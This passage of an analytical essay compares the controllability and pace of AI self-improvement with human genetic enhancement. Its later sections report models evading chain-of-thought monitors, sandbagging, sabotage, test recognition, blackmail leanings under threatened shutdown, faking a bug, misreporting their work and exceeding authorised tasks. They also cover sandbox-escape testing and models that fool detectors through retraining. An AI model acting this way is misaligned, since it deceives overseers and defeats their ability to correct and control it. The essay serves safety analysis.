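Real software would reach some limit long before infinitely many doublings, and nobody knows where that limit is. The comparison with the human route does not depend heavily on whether $r$ is above 1, because even in the top row, where the feedback loop is weakening, the thousandfold improvement arrives before one enhanced child has grown up.

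A thousandfold gain in efficiency is not a thousandfold gain in intelligence. Developers could use it to run more copies, run them faster or train a better model, and how much more capable the result would be is a separate question. A gain of nearly this size has already occurred. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of about 700, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). That is more than nine doublings in seven years. Progress was faster than in the top row of the table because companies kept hiring researchers and buying chips, which the model behind the table leaves out.

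### Estimates of the return to research

Good thought that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably start an explosion. The case of $r = 0.8$ is a counterexample, since AI does all the research in it and growth still slows. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point about Good, and they look for the conditions under which AI progress would speed up without any growth in staff or chips from outside the loop. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it is close to what an intelligence explosion means here. (They keep that term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time.)

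They measure the return to research by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Both rates are uncertain. For effort, they cite estimates that staff at the leading AI companies grew two to three times a year, that the total stock of AI chips grew about 3.3 times a year, and that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training a model. They give staff a third of the weight and chips the rest, which implies that research effort roughly tripled each year.

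The cited efficiency estimates differ widely, partly because some cover only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Dividing the logarithm of each estimate by the logarithm of 3, which represents a tripling of effort, gives the following values.

| Estimated gain in efficiency per year | Implied $r$ |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining, small models) | 0.4 |
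| 2.5 times (pretraining, largest models) | 0.8 |
| 3 times (pretraining) | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times (the whole of training) | 1.1 |
| 10 times (the whole of training) | 2.1 |

The published figures are therefore compatible with either a loop that fades or one that explodes. There is some reason to favour the lower values. Small models gained less than large ones, and Cunningham and colleagues say past progress in algorithms has depended on growth in computing power. If some of those improvements helped only because models kept getting bigger, research on a fixed number of chips would produce fewer of them.

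Economists have found that in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress takes an ever larger research effort, because each advance makes the next one harder. The same seems to hold for software. People sometimes apply these findings to machine intelligence, but the studies measure how fast ideas get harder to find when the product doesn't help find them. The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on AI systems helping with the research that improves them.

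### Experiments and other bottlenecks

The equation $dR/dt = S$ is the weakest part of the model because it treats research as thinking alone, when AI researchers also use a great deal of computing power to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing went into final training runs and the rest went to experiments. If a company had a million more AI researchers and the same number of chips, most of them would be waiting for computing time.

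A small change to the model shows how much this could matter. Suppose

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = S^{a},$$

where $a$ is the share of research progress that comes from thinking and the rest comes from a fixed supply of experiments. Growth now speeds up only if $a \times r$ is greater than 1. If $a$ is one half, $r$ has to be above 2, which only the highest of the estimates reaches. If $a$ is one third, the share of cost that goes to researchers' pay, $r$ has to be above 3, and none of them does.

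Better software also reduces the computing that experiments need. If a new method halves the computing needed to train a given model, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with models of that kind. This works as long as researchers can learn what they need from small models. If they have to test ideas at close to the scale of the newest systems, and those systems keep growing, the gain disappears. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative price of thinking and experiments to estimate how easily AI companies can substitute the first for the second, but their results were inconclusive. Until someone has a better estimate, I would not put much confidence in any forecast of an intelligence explosion, or in any claim to have ruled one out.

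Even a loop that speeds up might do so only for a while. AI will probably help more with some parts of model-building than with others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts. For example, training might require two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI systems might be able to improve only one of them. Cutting the computing power that process needs by a factor of ten reduces the total by 45%. Cutting it by a factor of a hundred reduces the total by just under half, and no further progress on that process can take the reduction past half. Some processes also have a natural ceiling. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double that share.

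AI will probably make the fastest improvements to AI systems where results are easy to check, such as in making a model run more efficiently. A new architecture is harder to check because testing it may require a long and expensive training run. For the same reason, AI systems could become much better at mathematics, programming and optimising algorithms without improving similarly at work where success is difficult to judge. People who measure AI by its effect on the economy would get little warning of an intelligence explosion confined to these skills. Such an explosion would not obviously be safer than a broader one, since a dangerous system could use programming and mathematics.

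In another, slower loop, more capable AI earns more revenue, companies spend the revenue on chips and data, and these make AI more capable again. This loop eases the limit on experiments, which the software loop cannot do alone, and could keep AI progress accelerating even with $r$ below 1. But it requires new chip factories and power stations, so it takes years, while the software loop might take months.

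### The evidence in 2026

To see how strong the loop is now, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities: the return to research, the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%, and the percentage by which capability rises when software efficiency rises by 1%. If the product is above 1, AI progress is speeding itself up. (In the simple model with $dR/dt = S$, the last two quantities multiply to exactly 1, which is why only $r$ mattered there.)

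They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research institute Epoch AI computes from many tests. On their tentative calibration, the loop would sustain itself if each point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been 9% since AI agents that write code arrived, so the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs. If $r$ is 1, and staff and chips stopped growing tomorrow, each doubling of software efficiency would take about a third longer than the last. They think the 9% figure has been rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

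The 9% comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity and may be too high. Epoch AI puts the recent growth of the index at about 14 points a year, and 9% compounded over 14 points would more than triple research productivity. Yet Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. Its engineers may produce code several times faster but still wait for the same experiments as before, or they may overestimate how much the models help them. Either would make the loop weaker than their reports suggest.

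Anthropic has also tried to measure directly how much of its research AI carries out. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to do the rating. The rise is steep, but a 26% share is consistent with the missing acceleration. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. Another year of increase at the same rate would be more worrying, because automating each further slice of the work adds more speed as the part left to people shrinks. Going from 26% to 50% would raise the speed from 1.35 times to twice the original, and going from 50% to 90% would raise it to ten times, if experiments allow it.

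The other much-quoted measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. By May, the best model it had tested had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring horizons longer than that.

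It is also unclear what a long horizon would mean. All the tasks are self-contained, and Kwa points out in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that most month-long tasks done by people require collaboration. A model with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or do the whole job alone. Kwa says there is no right answer, because METR has no tasks that involve going back and forth with a person. He accepts that there is a good argument for growth that eventually becomes faster than exponential, since AGI would have an infinite horizon and the measured horizon has to get there somehow. But forecasts depend heavily on how sharply the curve bends, and there is little data on that.

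The shorter doubling time may not be the start of an explosion. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a model based on the study of epidemics, which grow when each case causes more than one new case. The paper defines a similar reproduction number for AI development, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When this number is above 1, the effects of small improvements build up from one development cycle to the next. This threshold doesn't correspond to any particular level of capability. AI development could cross it before anyone saw progress speed up. Progress could also be very fast below the threshold, for example because companies were buying many more chips.

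With $r = 1.2$ and a first doubling of six months, the fourth doubling still takes a little over four months. An observer would need well over a year to see a change of that size, and would have trouble distinguishing it from noise. In METR's data, starting the trend in 2023 instead of 2024 changes the doubling time from 89 days to 131. So a government that waits for visible acceleration before acting may start very late. Cunningham and colleagues would rather have AI companies publish the inputs: how efficient their software is, how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. No data are available on how much computing power the companies devote to running AI systems that do research.

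### Whether slower growth is safer

People who want a slower transition usually think it would give safety work time to catch up. Vinding's *Thoughts on AI pause* sets out this argument for a pause in AI development, and it also underlies much of the support for the human route. He adds that even people who want a pause should ask whether it is achievable and whether the same effort would do more good elsewhere. The argument also depends on whether the extra time would in fact let safety work catch up.

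Extra time helps if errors can be detected before they become irreversible. That depends on how long an error takes to appear compared with how long the next step takes to arrive. Suppose that finding and correcting a fault in an AI system takes two months. If the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months, developers have time for three rounds of correction. With $r = 1.2$, the tenth doubling takes just over two months, which leaves time for one round. With $r = 0.8$, it takes more than two years, which leaves time for fourteen. On the machine route, slower growth therefore allows many more rounds of correction, and the extra rounds come late in the process, when the systems are most capable and correction is most valuable.

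The human route offers far fewer chances to learn from mistakes than its slowness suggests. Suppose a flaw in the character of enhanced people becomes clear only when they are about 25 and have some power over others. If generations are twenty years apart, the second will already have been born. Each step takes forty times as long as a six-month doubling, but the mistake is still repeated before anyone can learn from it. A cautious programme would wait longer, but the added safety would come from deciding to wait for results, which an AI developer could also do.

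Some errors would stay hidden however slowly machine intelligence grew. A mind might behave well while others can stop it and badly once they can't. Slow growth would delay that point, but people would learn nothing from the delay unless they had another way to find out what the mind would do. For errors of this kind, the argument for slow growth also depends on researchers using the time to invent better tests.

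Errors would also spread differently among AI models than among enhanced people. A developer who copies a flawed AI model a million times has a million flawed workers the same day, whereas flaws in enhanced people would be scattered among individuals with different genes and upbringings. One commenter on *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* thinks it would be fine if 1% of enhanced people were psychopaths, because the others could deal with them, though 10% would be a bit high. The commenter fears that a single careless AI project could ruin things for everybody. This reasoning seems right for independent flaws, but it would not hold for a side effect of the selection itself, such as slightly lower empathy from a variant that raises intelligence, because all the enhanced people would tend to share it.

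The case for slowness is stronger for institutions. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024, with many of its duties taking effect later. In the model with $r = 1.2$, software efficiency could improve a thousandfold in about the time between those two dates. Hänni also expects governments to start with a better understanding of the human route. Voters and politicians have some idea of what millions of Einsteins would be like, and much less idea of what a large number of AIs would be like. He points out that slower growth also means less change in any given period of a person's life, and more years before those at the frontier start to find that person useless.

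Still, institutions have to notice a problem before they can adapt to it, and slow change is easy to overlook. Hänni himself says that people and institutions are bad at tracking thinly spread harms, such as an action that slightly shortens everyone's life. Ordinary people's gradual loss of influence could be such a harm. Slower change also gives everyone more time, including companies that want weaker rules and governments that want the technology for their armies.

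Slowing one part of the process can make a later part faster. Suppose governments stopped research on AI software for two years but let companies keep multiplying their stock of chips by 3.3 a year, the recent rate. There would be eleven times as many chips when research resumed. If AI systems were doing the research by then, at a speed proportional to the number of chips, a doubling that would have taken six months would take seventeen days. This is an extreme case, since companies would presumably buy fewer chips during a pause. But anyone who wants slower growth to allow more time at the dangerous stage should care about limiting chips as well as software.

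### Risk per year and risk per transition

The main drawback of a slower rise in machine intelligence is that the world remains exposed to other dangers for longer. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of risk that respond differently to speed. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, and the total risk grows with the time spent in it. For example, a civilisation that can't deflect asteroids is at risk of a strike for as long as it lacks that ability. A step risk comes from making a transition, and it ends once the transition is complete. Its size need not depend much on how long the transition takes. For example, crossing a minefield twice as fast does not halve the chance of stepping on a mine.

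The creation of superintelligence is mostly a step risk. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and natural disasters are state risks, at least until a superintelligence or a better-organised humanity can control them. If such risks add up to a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe each year, and the human route takes 60 years longer than the machine route, then the extra risk is

$$1 - 0.999^{60} \approx 5.8\%.$$

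To make up for this, slower growth has to make the transition itself safer. If the fast transition carried a 20% risk of existential catastrophe, the slow one would have to lower it to about 15% to be equally good. If the fast one carried a 50% risk, the slow one would have to lower it to about 47%. This reduction is smaller because the 60 years of waiting would endanger a future that was already less likely to go well. If the fast transition carried a risk below 5.8%, even a perfectly safe slow transition would be the worse choice.

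The result depends heavily on the annual figure, which is a guess. At 0.01% a year, the total risk over 60 years is only 0.6%, and almost any gain in safety would justify the wait. At 0.5% a year, the total is 26%. The sum should include only risks that the earlier arrival of superintelligence would have removed, and an AI built in a hurry might not remove the risk of war between the countries racing to build it.

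Choosing a slow route adds an annual risk of its own, because somebody has to prevent everyone else from building superintelligent machines for those 60 years. If the ban had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, the chance that it would collapse at some point would be about 70%. A collapse would not itself be a catastrophe, and the years gained before it might be useful. But the world would have borne the burdens of part of the delay and then faced the fast transition anyway, perhaps with more chips than before.

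The transition is also more than a single step. It may include a period in which AI systems can help with an attack or a coup but can't yet help much with defence. The danger would depend on how long that period lasted, and a slower transition would prolong it. The same is true of a period in which a few thousand enhanced people have great advantages over everyone else and no established place in law or politics. Moving faster through such periods could reduce risk. The best pace might therefore be slow just before irreversible steps and faster through inherently unstable conditions. I know of no proposal for either route that offers this much control over the pace.

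### Starting late and growing slowly

Hänni thinks the human route has two advantages for alignment, a late start and slow growth after that start. He disagrees with Millidge, who counts only the late start.

Both advantages give people more years, but years before enhancement starts are useful for different things than years after it. For example, 60 extra years could be spent in two ways. In the first, nothing happens for 50 years and then human intelligence rises very fast for ten. In the second, enhancement begins after ten years and intelligence rises slowly for 50. The exposure to other risks is 5.8% in both cases. In the first case, people spend most of the time preparing for enhanced minds that don't exist yet, and much of that preparation may address the wrong problems. In the second, they can study the first enhanced children as they grow up, and then change the next group's schooling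 or genes, or decide not to create another group.

Hänni is therefore right that pace matters after the start, and the years after it are probably worth more than the years before. The same would be true of AI development if governments could hold it to the same pace, and the machine route would then have the advantage of many more experiments per year. But the human route is slow without anyone having to enforce it, because no company can shorten a childhood to get ahead of a competitor.

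The argument about pace does not address Millidge's main point, that nobody can correct a human mind that has gone wrong. Researchers could watch enhanced adults for decades and learn what was wrong with them, but still have no way to fix it.

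## What can be inspected, tested, corrected and stopped

Controllability is the ability to read what happens inside a mind, test it repeatedly from the same state, correct it when it has gone wrong, limit its copying and reach, and halt the process that makes such minds. Millidge argues that AI developers can already read, test and change their systems in ways that no one can with a person.

Developers know how an AI system learns, which data it learned from and what they rewarded it for, even if they don't know in detail what it learned. They can record its internal activity without disturbing it or revealing that they are watching, and they can run copies of one saved version through different trials. Neuroscientists have no comparable tools for studying people. Brain scans can pick out some words, images and decisions in simple settings, but Millidge thinks them very unlikely to expose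 a plot, and people always know when they are in a scanner. Control over the genome doesn't help much either, because its users would have to know in fine detail how genetic differences shape character, and each experiment would take about twenty years. He concludes that if people cannot align machines with these tools, they have no hope of aligning enhanced humans without them.

That conclusion follows only if both kinds of mind are about equally likely to start out bad. A mind that rarely needs correcting can be safe under weak controls, and Hänni expects humans to rarely need correcting. Reading an AI system's reasoning, which Millidge considered the easiest tool, has also become less reliable since he wrote.

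### Reading a mind

Many AI models write out their working before they answer. Developers call this text the chain of thought and use other AI models to monitor it for signs of deceit or sabotage. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* listed expanded monitoring of this kind among the company's new safeguards. Sixteen days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

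Astra had more control over its chain of thought than Sol, scoring 60.9% against 16.1% on a measure reported by Forkast. This makes Astra harder to monitor by reading its chain of thought, although Forkast describes the rise as an improvement. Astra was also less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes carry out assigned acts of sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid messages in innocent-looking text, which suggests that it can evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

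OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but the flags alone can't show that Astra behaves better, because a model that is better at evading monitors might also draw fewer. Improved behaviour may well be the better explanation, since Astra evaded monitors mostly when testers asked it to.

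Part of the loss may come from Astra's design. It uses a looped architecture, which runs the model's internal state through the same layers several times, allowing more computation before the model produces any text. Several experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard.

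Developers can expect to lose some access to models' reasoning through ordinary progress, even without a change in design. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control the reasoning they do write. Models that are better at predicting text tend to need less written reasoning. A model can gain more control over what it writes through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, or through training on text that other models produced. OpenAI calls these two measures imperfect proxies, but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

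Millidge expected that even if AI systems stopped reasoning in words, researchers could decode their internal activity directly. The best evidence for this comes from Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, a vector, which successive layers update. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers computed

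$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in the text, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last layer's vector at the same position or a later one. $J_\ell$ is the average effect, over a thousand sample texts, that a small change inside the model has on its upcoming output. To read the model's state at some point, the researchers multiply its vector by $J_\ell$ and apply the step that normally turns the last layer's vector into words. The result is a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to output, now or later, whether or not it ever does.

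In one staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an AI assistant reading emails which showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model had written anything, its lists included "leverage", "survival" and "threatening". In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug and decided to invent one. "Panic" appeared in its lists at the moment of the decision, and "fake" appeared as it began to add the bug. The researchers also examined two models deliberately trained to misbehave. The lists included "reward" and "bias" for a model trained to exploit its graders' biases, and "secretly" and "trick" for one disposed to write malicious code.

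No one can do anything like this with a human brain, but the listed words still need interpreting. When Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results, "fake" appeared because the model had correctly recognised them as false. The same word could also accompany the model's own dishonesty. The method also misses concepts that need more than one token, the unit of text a model works with, and it gives mostly noise for roughly the first third of the layers. A model can still speak fluently and make many automatic inferences when this part of its activity is suppressed. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a sufficiently practised misbehaviour might bypass this activity too. An auditor could then miss deceit because it had become routine.

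### Testing from the same state

A developer can run a saved model through the same scenario hundreds of times, with no memory carried from one run to the next. Gurnee and colleagues ran the blackmail scenario 180 times, using six versions of the prompt. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail, but in 71% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. After the researchers suppressed the internal directions associated with words such as "fictional", "scenario" and "simulation", the model identified the test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or about 7%.

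Sonnet 4.5 still refused in most of the altered runs, often because it judged blackmail to be wrong. Its good behaviour therefore didn't depend entirely on recognising the test, but the original 180 runs had made it look safer than it was. The altered model had lost part of its ability to recognise fiction, so the 7% figure is not an estimate of how often the version customers use would blackmail someone in a real office. No experiment on a person could so directly separate good character from good behaviour under observation.

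Even if a model doesn't recognize that it is being tested, 180 clean runs don't rule out rare misbehavior. A model that attempts blackmail once in a thousand such situations has an 84% chance of passing all 180, and would attempt it about a thousand times in a million situations. A developer can address this by running many more tests. But if the model can tell tests from real use, the extra runs only measure more precisely how it behaves in tests.

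In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had. It was also better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. He infers that future versions will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course, but two models are weak evidence for that. He also accepts that monitors which see both a model's reasoning and its actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

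People also know when others are testing them, and an interviewer can't return a candidate to her earlier state and repeat the interview. But a person who wants to hide bad values has to do so throughout her life, among relatives, colleagues and rivals who remember what she did and talk to each other. Some people manage this for decades. An AI model only has to distinguish the test from the real opportunity, and each new conversation may give it a fresh start.

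### Changing a mind

Developers can withhold a model while they try to correct its behaviour. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but shelved it over safety concerns. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's own tests. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (Digital Trends) adds that the company would look for the cause and keep refining the underlying model.

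The same report says that GPT-6.1 Astra had become less likely to stop before completing a task, but also more willing to push past limits. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the balance is difficult to find. Developers can change almost anything in a model, but they may not be able to change one habit without affecting another.

Retraining also has a weakness that gets worse as tests become easier to pass dishonestly. Suppose half of all training runs produce a sound model, 40% produce one whose faults show up in tests, and 10% produce one whose faults stay hidden. The developer discards every model that fails and trains again until one passes. The chance that the final model has a hidden fault is then

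$$\frac{0.10}{0.50 + 0.10} \approx 17\%.$$

The developer has cut the risk of a faulty model from 50% to 17%, which is a large gain. But all the remaining risk comes from faults that the tests cannot find, so further attempts will not reduce it. Millidge acknowledges that a developer who keeps retraining has either removed the fault or ended up with a model that fools the detector. Training a model directly on the monitor's verdicts would be worse still, since the model could learn how to satisfy the monitor.

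The obstacles to inspecting and correcting people are partly technical and partly moral. Neuroscientists cannot store a brain's state and restore it later, and if they could, they would still need permission. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids medical experiments without free consent. It also protects freedom of thought, and governments may not suspend that protection even in an emergency. Courts can punish what people do and, under narrow conditions, order treatment for someone whose mental illness makes them dangerous, but they cannot impose new values on an adult who has broken no law.

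Millidge asks what a society would do if a tenth of its enhanced people turned out to be plotting to seize power, and concludes that execution, lifelong imprisonment and forced re-education all lead towards dystopia. He rightly presents this as a disadvantage of the human route, but the limits on correcting enhanced people also protect everyone else. A government that could reset its enhanced citizens could also reset its critics, and doctors have abused much cruder tools. In the mid-twentieth century, surgeons lobotomised tens of thousands of people, many of whom had no real say.

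An AI company's power to retrain its models deserves some of the same suspicion, because how much safety it brings depends on who has it. The company can use it to remove a dangerous behavior, but a few employees, or a government with influence over them, can also use it to change the goals of millions of copies of a model in a day.

### Limiting copies and reach

Enhanced humans are much easier to control in this respect. A person has one body, which can be in only one place at a time and needs sleep. A gifted criminal can recruit followers, but he can't make a thousand copies of himself within days. Any children he has will take twenty years to grow up and may not want to help him.

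Rolling back an AI model works only while the developer holds every copy. The model is a file that can be copied quickly. One with a trillion parameters, the numbers set in training, takes up a terabyte at one byte per parameter, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 13 minutes. If someone steals or publishes the file, the developer can still retrain its own version but can't control the other copies.

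Companies have begun to spend heavily on this problem. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, to make theft harder. The company has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said this was representative of what AI-driven searches were uncovering across the industry. The number shows that these searches work, and that even a company that takes security seriously had many issues to find.

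A developer must also limit what its models can access while they work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a review by METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety. The reviewers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. OpenAI also had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and repaired the flaws they found. Such testing is an advantage of the machine route, because it would be unethical to raise enhanced people in confinement to test whether they could escape. But it makes developers rely on AI systems to find flaws that other AI systems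 might exploit.

### Halting the process

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies showed that they could stop training, at least briefly. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September and resumed on 1 October, after tightening security and barring internet access. On 30 November, Anthropic said it would delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei as calling a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states might then build AI first. He considered six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

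Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model in research on its successors, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The wait interrupts the loop that could cause an intelligence explosion, but it is much shorter than the two months allowed in the earlier example for finding and correcting a single fault.

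All these halts were voluntary and temporary, and none stopped the industry. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September and had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November. The newer model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Amodei has proposed a law, not yet enacted, that would let regulators block the training or internal use of a model with unacceptable risks.

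Governments already have much stronger legal powers over one method on the human route, germline editing, which changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020) and found no country that expressly allowed anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Seventy countries prohibited it, and five more prohibited it with possible exceptions. The Oviedo Convention, a European treaty on biomedicine that binds about thirty states, forbids interventions that aim to change the genome of a person's descendants.

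The United States has no criminal ban on heritable editing, but since 2015 Congress has attached a clause to the Food and Drug Administration's funding that prevents the agency from considering any clinical trial of it. No such trial can legally go ahead without the agency, so the clause works as a ban that Congress has to renew each year. British law allows clinics to transfer only embryos with unaltered nuclear DNA. It also requires the eggs and sperm to come from ovaries and testes, which rules out the laboratory-made ones that iterated embryo selection would need. Ordinary embryo selection is much less restricted, at least in the United States.

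In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. This was the first such case, and Chinese guidelines prohibited it. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China has since made implanting edited embryos a crime. A small laboratory can evade the law, but a few edited children do not change the global balance of power. Changing it would take thousands of births, which neighbours, teachers and tax officials would notice, whereas one hidden AI training run might be enough.

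Large training runs are hard to hide because officials can detect a big data centre's energy use, heat and chips, as TsviBT points out in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. He thinks more theoretical research, which people can do with ordinary computers and conversation, is much harder to detect or even define. It is less likely to set off an intelligence explosion soon, but it may contribute more in the long run. A ban on large runs would therefore delay progress without ending it.

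Stopping the human route also would not undo the enhancements already made. Suppose a country produces ten million enhanced children a year, the number Millidge's cost estimate would allow, and a common flaw becomes clear when the eldest are 25. If the government closes every clinic that day, about 250 million enhanced people are already alive. They have the same rights as anyone else, and the youngest won't reach 25 for another 25 years. A developer that ends an AI programme can shut down its models too, provided it still has all the copies.

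### What holds people in check

Societies have never been able to inspect people's minds or reset them, and they manage dangerous people by other means. Even a very able person depends on others for food, money, equipment and cooperation. People who break the law risk punishment, and a bad reputation makes allies harder to find. People are also similar enough psychologically to guess at one another's motives, and they usually have years of behaviour to judge from.

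Judging sincerity on the spot is the weakest of these checks. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined studies with more than 24,000 participants and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truth 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Track records are much more informative because they include what someone did when lying would have benefited them. Enhanced people would have such records from childhood, long before anyone gave them power.

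The checks would weaken as the gap in ability grew. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, TsviBT lists reasons why raising human intelligence might increase the risk from AGI. He supports enhancement and warns that many of the reasons, as presented, don't match his own beliefs, though some give him real pause. One of these reasons is that very intelligent people would be unlike the people social institutions evolved to handle. Other people might find it harder to understand what they were doing, notice when they were lying or overconfident, or punish them effectively. Society might also fail to give them sympathetic company and useful roles, or to seem sane enough to them not to need reckless change.

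TsviBT also suggests that parents who use enhancement while it is still controversial may be unusually willing to ignore rules and may pass on that attitude. Persecution could also make the children reckless or antisocial. These worries concern who chooses the technology and how others react, so a government could address them without understanding the genetics. It could widen access, protect the children from discrimination, and make sure they grow up among ordinary classmates.

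The controls on people are strongest at the start of the human route and weaken as the gap in intelligence grows. A person 30 IQ points above her colleagues still needs them, and societies have long experience of such people. A group far beyond the present human range might need nobody outside it once it was large enough to run its own laboratories, companies and police. The controls also depend on ordinary people keeping some power, since a court can't restrain people it has no means to arrest.

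### One bad mind in a hundred

Suppose each new mind has a 1% chance of having bad values. Among 1,000 independent people, about ten will have bad values, and the chance that none will is about one in 23,000. The expected number is also ten among 1,000 copies of a single AI system, but there is a 99% chance that none has bad values and a 1% chance that all do.

Whether independent people or copies of one mind are more dangerous depends on how many bad minds it takes to cause a catastrophe. If one is enough, a group of 1,000 independent people will almost certainly include one, and the copies are far safer. If it takes a hundred acting together, the ten bad people in that group can do limited harm while the other 990 keep them in check, and the copies are the greater danger. The human group is more dangerous if its members have access to a weapon that one person could use to kill millions,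 and safer if there are strong police, good defences and divided authority.

Both kinds of population are more complicated than that. Enhanced people could share genes, schools and a common outlook. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a shared fault in their selection or upbringing makes 15% of them bad, and that otherwise only about 0.26% are bad. The average is still 1%. Different companies also build different AI systems, so the thousand AI minds could be ten systems with 100 copies each, where each system has its own 1% chance of being bad. The table gives the chance of reaching each number of bad minds.

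| Population of 1,000 | At least 1 bad | At least 100 bad | At least 500 bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent people | almost 100% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| People with a possible shared fault | 93% | 5% | almost 0 |
| Copies of one AI system | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Copies of ten independent AI systems | 9.6% | 9.6% | almost 0 |

The shared fault greatly weakens the case for human variety. If 100 bad minds are enough for a catastrophe, these people are five times as dangerous as copies of one system, even though each person is no more likely to be bad than before. An enhancement programme could reduce this risk by using different methods, drawing on different populations and raising the children in many places. A single national programme that selected for the same traits and educated its children together would increase it.

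TsviBT worries that a large early group of enhanced people might form a close community whose members made the same mistakes and did less to check one another's faults. Both society and the group itself might trust the group too much, and its members could persuade others to let them pursue AGI when they should not. This could happen even without bad values, because honest members of an admired group can all be wrong about the same thing, and the ordinary people who might have corrected them may assume that the cleverer side is right.

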